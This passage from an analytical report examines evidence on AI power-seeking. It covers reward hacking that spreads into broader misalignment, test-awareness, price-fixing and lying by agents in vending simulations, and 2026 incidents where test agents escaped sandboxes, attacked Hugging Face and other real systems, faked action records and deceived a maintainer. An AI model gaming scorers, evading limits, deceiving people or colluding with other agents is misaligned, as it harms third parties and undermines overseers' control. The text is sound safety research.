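Training for points raised power and violations by more than 60 per cent. However, the agent with the penalty kept 93 per cent of the points and lost about 90 per cent of the extra power, so most of that power was unnecessary for scoring well. Like Turner and colleagues' formal definition, the power score does not account for an agent's reasons, so seizing a crown counts the same whether the agent does it for points or to keep its options open. The power score is also a running total, so an agent that survives longer has more chances to add to it.

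Llama 2's low scores are weak evidence of restraint because it played the games barely better than chance. More capable language models faced the same conflict as the trained agents. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, reports that GPT-4 showed a sharp trade-off between behaving ethically and achieving its goals.

### Whether cheating spreads

The MACHIAVELLI results leave open whether an agent would carry such habits out of the game. Researchers have studied this mostly with reward hacking, or scoring well on a stated measure without doing what the designers wanted. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained language models on examples of low-stakes cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes one of the training tasks, writing a thank-you note. The grader counts phrases like "grateful", so a model can get full marks by repeating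 them, however bad the note is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that the trained models also cheated in new settings and in some cases behaved harmfully in unrelated ways.

Those models learned from written examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead trained models by trial and error on coding tasks from the company's own training. A program could pass the automatic checks on these tasks without solving the problem, and the models learned about these loopholes from hints in their instructions or from invented documents, such as fake news articles. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers'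 aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour.

No coding task rewarded sabotage, so something else must explain the spread. Jose and Stastny suggest pretraining. Human writing presumably links cheating with other bad behaviour, and a model rewarded for cheating may start to act like the sort of character who cheats.

The researchers reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. A program could pass by quitting before the tests ran, or by recognizing each test and returning the expected answer. The researchers then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour. Eight came from conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the model. The other two put the model in an invented company. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the company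 from installing a system to monitor it. In the other, it could falsely accuse a human colleague to enlarge its own role.

Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to. A version of the training with the loopholes closed served as a further control. Inoculation prompting adds one sentence to the training instructions, telling the model that reward hacking counts as aligned behaviour in this case. Models trained this way still cheated, but they misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat.

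Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message before the coding tasks, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model then described cheating favourably, even when someone argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without this training. A model's descriptions of a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from practising that behaviour.

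Another experiment used documents to create an association the model did not already have. The documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model that read them and then learned to cheat justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. So learning the same trick in the same exercise can affect two models' other behavior differently, depending on what each associates with the trick. For example, a language model might learn in the toy warehouse to mark orders as delivered before they were. Whether it then lied in its emails could depend on whether its instructions had presented the trick as fraud or as part of the game.

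### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have found weaker or less consistent effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used four openly available models to repeat Anthropic's experiment. It included six tests of misbehaviour, two of them the tests set in an invented company. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses in some of the worst runs with hints, and in every run where a model learned to cheat after reading documents.

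| Model and source of knowledge about loopholes | Average of six tests | Obstructing monitoring | Falsely accusing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, hints | 4.0 | 1 | 18 |
| Olmo 32B, hints | 6.4 | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, hints | 4.1 | 18 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

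In the run with the highest average across the six tests, false accusations account for 65 of the total 77 percentage points. That run is less impressive because the 7B model also drifted towards misbehaviour in a control with the same training but no loopholes, where it did not learn to cheat. The increase was clearer for the 32B model trained on documents. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed hardly any increase with hints. When the researchers accidentally gave it both documents and hints, it learned to cheat, but its misalignment score fell.

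Other researchers reported online in 2026 that they had trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of coding tasks, without telling them about the loopholes. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes cheated in unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training. GPT-OSS did not misbehave more widely even when the researchers told it that cheating was evil and kept rewarding it for cheating. The researchers think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. A commenter said that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published results exaggerate how often learning to cheat leads to wider misbehavior.

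*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how exploiting one measure can escalate spontaneously into severe misbehaviour. These experiments support the claim that this can happen, but give no reason to think it usually does. They also don't show which of the differences between them matters, because the models, the loopholes, the variety of tasks and the way the models learned about cheating all differed from one experiment to another.

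The evidence on inoculation prompting is similarly mixed. Golechha and colleagues tried six wordings on Olmo 7B, with one training run for each. In the two company tests, misbehaviour was highest after inoculation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a large benefit in two small Qwen models, which cheated almost every time while their instructions pointed to the loophole and almost never after that instruction was removed. Cheating that depends on an instruction is easier to contain, but a company would have to be sure that nothing in real use resembled the instruction.

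Teaching a model good rules beforehand gives limited protection against learning to cheat. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation, and then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks. The same rewards raised the cheating rate of the original model, which had not been taught the rules, from 3 to 38 per cent on one set of impossible tasks. The models taught the rules also learned to cheat on coding tasks. But they still cheated less than the original on the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, which involve writing short texts, so the rules kept some influence outside the new training.

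All of these tests were artificial, with invented companies and colleagues, so a positive result shows that a habit spread from one exercise to another but not that it would spread to a real company. Another language model judged most of the transcripts. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment when assessing smaller models, and used a stricter judge instead.

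The false-accusation test comes closest to measuring a tendency to seek power, because the model can gain influence that was never available in its coding tasks. But a model that had become generally malicious might accuse the colleague even if it gained nothing. Researchers could check by running the same scenario without the expansion of the AI's role. If a model made the accusation in 65 per cent of runs with the gain and 60 per cent without it, the prospect of influence would explain very little of the behaviour. If the second figure were 5 per cent, the model would be accusing the colleague largely to gain influence, which would be much stronger evidence of power-seeking.

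### Taking a situation to be real

A language model can suspect that an exercise is artificial, unlike the scheduler, which has no concept of a real warehouse. This makes the model's behaviour in an exercise harder to interpret. It might behave well because it thinks it is being graded, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models free access to the email of invented companies. Anthropic later wrote on its alignment research blog that leading models took harmful actions in these exercises, in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test.

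This result is worrying because it suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. But the comparison groups runs by what the model said, and a third factor could have affected both what it said and what it did. For example, focusing on the threat to its position in some runs might have made the scenario seem more vivid and blackmail more attractive. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing misbehaviour in the original blackmail scenarios. It now looks for failures in a wider range of simulated workplaces, where agents have altered records and concealed code changes.

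Changing what a model reads about its situation gives better evidence about cause. Golechha and colleagues added phrases to the instructions of an Olmo 32B model that had learned to cheat. Phrases suggesting that it was being tested reduced misbehaviour more than phrases urging it to behave well. In the monitoring scenario, some responses to these instructions contained explicit reasoning about being tested, and the judge rated all of these responses as aligned. The researchers are not confident in the effect, because the differences were small and they tried only two models. The other model, which had not learned to cheat, misbehaved slightly more with some of the same phrases.

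Believing that it is in a simulation can make a model less careful or more careful. At a conference covered by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, showed Claude Fable 5's reasoning from a simulated vending-machine business. The model decided it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. The same kind of belief made another model more careful. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing deal as risky and probably against the rules, and that such models sometimes reasoned about what punishments the programmers might have included.

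These results are compatible if the model's behaviour depends on the consequences it expects in a simulation. It may behave well if it expects to be graded, and badly if it expects the victims to be imaginary. Its behaviour in either case is weak evidence of what it would do with real customers and no grader.

The belief a model states may also differ from the one that guides its actions. Anthropic examined a case from 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during what was meant to be an exercise. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but its surroundings contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic judged its actions consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it plainer that the situation was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

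An experiment by Khursheed and colleagues suggests how such a gap could arise. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of these requests before the training and 82 per cent after 60 steps. Models that had first learned to follow rules against causing harm took longer, but after 120 steps they reached about the same rate as the original. Before giving a harmful answer, these models argued 92 per cent of the time that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34 per cent for the original model.

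Training that rewards a forbidden act may therefore also produce a model that is good at explaining why the act is allowed. "This is only a simulation" would be a convenient explanation. If the model is using it as an excuse, correcting the belief would not change the behaviour, because the model would find another excuse. Only tests that alter the evidence, as Anthropic's edited transcripts did, can distinguish an excuse from a sincere mistake.

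Another approach is to make tests harder to tell apart from ordinary use. OpenAI researchers report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that models thought they were being tested about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. They also used the simulation to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They compared eleven types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For eight of them, the simulation gave a better estimate than the rate from previous real use.

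### A simulated business and a real one

Running a small shop is one of the few jobs that researchers have given language models both in simulation and in the real world. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, simulates a single vending machine. The model searches for products, emails suppliers and directs a second agent that restocks the machine.

In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 18 simulated days, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. When restocking failed, it looked for a support team that did not exist, announced by email that it was closing the business, and then complained of unauthorized charges when the simulated fees continued. The idea of closing a business came from the model's general knowledge of the world and apparently had no equivalent in the simulator. This reverses the scheduler's situation, because the agent's model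 of the world was richer than its environment. If someone had connected the same email tool to real accounts, the notices would have gone to real people.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a simulated year, averages results over five runs per model and adds difficulties such as suppliers who try to cheat the agent. In a variant called Arena, several models each run a machine at the same location. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward, unlike in a test that ends with one transaction. A business simulation can therefore reward strategies whose benefits come later, which the scheduler's 80-order episodes could not.

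Several Claude models have used dishonest strategies in these simulations. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organized price-fixing in Arena, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in simulated time. Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the misconduct returned with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in other business simulations.

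Claude Opus 5 then set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says the model invented bids from suppliers, but cautions that the result does not prove it would act the same way in a live business. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), a trade report, counts 11 broken agreements. A rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had started by persuading the others to accept a minimum price and then undercutting them.

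One of Fable 5's plans is better evidence of power-seeking than any of the lies. Fable 5 proposed to supply a competitor wholesale so that the competitor would come to depend on it, and wrote that it would then "control the supply chain". The plan offered immediate profit, but Fable 5 also cited the control it would gain later, including over the competitor's prices. This fits the definition of power-seeking within a model, as far as Fable 5's stated reasoning can be trusted. Fable 5 did not need years of simulated trade to learn this strategy, because business books and news stories often describe it. It would have the same knowledge in a real market.

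Anthropic and Andon Labs have also had Claude run a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on the second phase (2025) recounts that the shop lost money, that staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that the model once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

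For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added better tools for tracking costs and customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Making the model check prices and delivery times before answering customers helped a good deal. A second AI agent, added as chief executive, probably helped less. After Anthropic added it, discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the agent approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

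The remaining failures happened because the agents were too agreeable or knew too little. The shopkeeper and its chief executive agreed to a contract for future onions until someone told them that American law forbids such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered a member of staff a job as a security guard for less than the minimum wage, and announced that a human employee was the new chief executive after accepting an unsupported claim about a vote. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

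The published comparisons between Claude's ruthless behavior in simulation and its gentle behavior in a real shop mostly involve different models. Opus 4.6 and later models were ruthless in the simulation, whereas the second phase of the shop used Sonnet models. Sonnet 4.5 appeared in both settings and behaved much the same way in each. Andon Labs reports that in the simulation it refused to fix prices and gave ethical reasons. In the shop it was honest and easily exploited. This suggests that the change of model explains at least some of the difference in behavior.

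The settings differed in other ways too. In Arena, the model competes against rivals whom it can cheat and who may cheat first. The office shop had no competitor, and its customers included colleagues trying to trick the model for fun. The model running the shop could not access a payment system and had to ask a human before buying anything. Restrictions like these may have prevented misconduct that the model would otherwise have attempted, or it may not have attempted any even without them.

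Andon Labs has put more agents into real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, which the company monitored for power-seeking, deception and reward hacking as well as for competence. By 2026, according to AI Engineer, Andon Labs had agents running a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and one of its founders said that the agents had advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired people. The scheduler could never have this kind of real-world influence, because hiring is not among its outputs. But hiring is an ordinary part of running a café, and does not by itself indicate that the agents wanted more staff under their control.

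A fair comparison would use one model, with the same instructions and permissions, in a real shop and a simulated one. Researchers could record a month of messages and deliveries at the real shop, replay the opening days in the simulator, and count how often the model lied or tried to make a supplier dependent on it. They would also need to vary the evidence that the shop was real, for example by including delivery photographs in half of the simulated runs. If the rate of misconduct changed with the photographs under the same sales conditions, the model's belief about whether the shop was real would be affecting its choices, regardless of what it wrote about simulations.

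## Reports of test agents that reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents in exercises had acted on real computers or real people. In each case, the agents were working on an artificial task with tools that could reach well beyond it. Although nobody designed these cases as experiments, they are unusually direct evidence of how behaviour in a simplified environment can affect the outside world.

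All the exercises tested skill at breaking into computers. Typically, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a made-up target. It acts by writing commands and programs, so it can take an enormous number of different actions, and the designers rely mainly on limiting what its computer can connect to. If that limit fails, the same commands can reach real systems, even though the agent hasn't changed.

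### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must get the flag by using a specified flaw in a piece of software and no other. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, although agents could install software from a package store inside its network. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against hacking switched off.

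The actual environment was less closed than this. OpenAI writes in its technical report that agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package store in May. One agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By late May some agents had reached the internet through the store, and in late June agents gained administrator access to the store. Their traffic crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI then installed a fresh copy, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

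Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company's own chronology supports this. After an alert on 27 June, staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages in the store. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

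Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of the company's computers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also used an account at another company and a program that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had put online. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents clearly had real-world influence, but their reasons for acting are harder to establish.

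### A check that did not exist

The attack makes sense only given what the agents believed about their score. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the named flaw. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have produced the right one. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

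OpenAI had not included this check in its version of the test. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out. Instead they spent days trying to fool a scorer that existed only in their model of the test. Some tried to replace their impossible targets with easier ones, some tried to falsify the records of their actions, and others looked for information about how the scorer worked. The vending-machine agent that tried to close its business had also acted on something its environment did not contain.

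METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn about the scorer. METR had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
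| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Exploring whatever became available | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model classified about 60 of the agents as acting mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 as acting mainly to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts overlap, because an agent might look for the record of an earlier attempt either to copy the answer or to see how the scorer had treated it. Both describe reward hacking, but they suggest different precautions, since keeping the answers off the internet would not have deterred an agent that already had its flag and was trying to find out how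 to make it look legitimate.

METR found that these agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally had some effect, as when one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. But METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

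### Whether the agents were seeking power

Some of this behaviour fits the definition of power-seeking. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed a general interest in infrastructure or credentials. Many had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something useful. One reasoned that general capabilities could benefit its community of peers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. He presents this as a milder interpretation, but mapping out its capabilities is also a way for an agent to gain options.

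There is also strong evidence that they wanted this access to help them complete their tasks. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. If the agents had wanted access whatever their task, the difference should have been smaller. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because an agent that solves its task stops running and has less time to gather anything.

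The agents also showed little of the self-protection that Omohundro predicted. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their run or destroy their only chance of finishing their task, because the results might help the others. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer accepted. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose. Their choices are evidence against a strong drive to keep running, but not against power-seeking by the group, which could gain access and information by sacrificing some of its members.

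For reasons METR does not know, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, including all those METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Because they stopped, nobody saw whether they would have given up their access once they had found a way to pass the test. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, and some responded by waiting or telling the others that their credentials no longer worked.

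On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used these to become administrators again, and agents went on to gain control of more of OpenAI's own systems. In a simulator that resets after every episode, the keys and code would have been erased, and the later agents would have had to start from nothing.

### What training had rewarded

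OpenAI's review of earlier training suggests that the agents may have acted as they did because training had rewarded workarounds, an explanation that does not require them to have wanted power. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a specified update time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted privileges, used them to change the time, and received its reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded too.

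OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents did not become much more common, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication arose from training with an approved tool for working with other agents.

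This is the same kind of real-world feedback that produced the evolved radio. The agents had trained in a leaky environment and then met a similar leak in the test, so they did not have to transfer a tendency from a sealed simulation to the real world. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on trends during training, when much else about the model was also changing. A better test would train a second model on the same tasks with the leaks closed, as Jose and Stastny did with their coding problems.

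### Anthropic's misconfigured exercises

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the computers were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

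The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke into its systems. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run, it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

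Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages. The package sent back the company's credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later examined this case with edited transcripts.

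An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after working out that the computer it had reached had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic notes that this model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop, but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI called its agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Anthropic's description fits the research model best, because correcting that model's belief was enough to change its behaviour. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model carried on after recognising that the system was real. But Opus 4.7's explanation that the company must be part of the challenge was not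 absurd, given that the model's instructions placed no limits on where to look for the flag.

Mythos 5 also tried to get money, which Omohundro expected almost any capable agent to seek. It needed an account to publish its package, and the account required an email address. The first email providers it tried required a phone number. When it couldn't find a free number, it tried several ways of raising money to pay for one, all of which failed. It then found an email provider it could use without a number and continued the attack. An agent that sought money for its general usefulness would have had a reason to keep trying to raise it. Mythos 5 apparently sought money only to buy the phone number, so the episode is better evidence of an agent broadening its methods to complete a task than of one seeking power.

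### AISI's tests with an open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges set in simulated computer networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. It did not anticipate that the agents would use the connection against real people. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists as one possible cause that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online.

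AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate incidents.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no harm from any of the runs, although it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

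AISI concludes that the agent was trying to solve the challenge and that the deception was a by-product. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks cannot fully explain these actions.

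In the behaviour closest to power-seeking, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. This gave them more options, as the leftover keys did at OpenAI, but the accounts were still a means of solving the same challenge. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. This is evidence against a general drive to control their surroundings, but it is weak because agents with an open internet connection had less reason to break out.

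AISI does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and calls the evidence so far mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its deception resembles the lies that models told in simulated businesses. If it knew the maintainer was real, it was willing to deceive a real person to pass a test.

### Selection and missing denominators

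These cases became public because someone noticed them. Hugging Face detected its own intrusion, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two victims it had managed to contact by the time of its report had noticed nothing. Other incidents may well remain undiscovered.

The known cases also make agents look more dangerous than is typical, because the developers had asked the agents to break into computers and had removed safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its commercial products made agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. METR did not check this result, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its remit.

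The reports are hard to turn into rates. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic's total covers every run it reviewed in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and most of those may never have offered the same opportunity. If, for example, only 60 runs combined an open connection with a simulated target that the model had trouble reaching, the rate under those conditions would be one in ten. AISI's figures have a clearer denominator. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in about a fifth of its runs, but these figures come from only two challenges.

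Of the 533 OpenAI agents that were active on the message board when the attack began and had been there for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent joined in. The agents read one another's messages and many followed the same few coordinators, so their decisions were not independent. If OpenAI had repeated the whole test, perhaps no agent would have found the first Hugging Face credentials and none would have joined. METR's transcripts also come from agents that used the board, so they are little help in explaining why tens of thousands of others did not use it.

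### Who investigates, and what written reasoning can establish

Each organisation investigated its own tests and had a reason to prefer some explanations to others. A developer may find it easier to admit to misconfiguring a computer than to building a model that ignores limits. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators instead suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. This is hard to believe in the largest case, because Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement five days before OpenAI took responsibility, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

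METR's investigation is the most independent evidence about any of these cases, but OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also acknowledges that it considered whether such a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. Anthropic and AISI also announced plans for METR to review their incidents.

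The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR believes a full investigation should answer both, and that such an investigation could take weeks or months. The second question matters most for power-seeking, because an agent's breaking into a company to pass a test does not show whether it would also resist people who tried to stop it.

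METR based most of its conclusions about the agents' motives on their written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied but could not rule this out.

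There is some reason to trust the agents' reasoning, which was probably not written to mislead a reader. They made no apparent effort to disguise it, and they wrote openly about cheating and falsifying the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain actions or results that the agents successfully faked, all in small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and rarely mentioned hiding anything from people.

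An agent's reasoning can be sincere and still leave out the cause of its behaviour. If training had rewarded agents for collecting any access they could find, an agent might collect credentials out of habit and write that the credentials could help it understand the scorer. Someone could test this by telling agents partway through an attack on a dummy company that their flags would pass, and seeing whether they stopped. METR could not run such a test on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.
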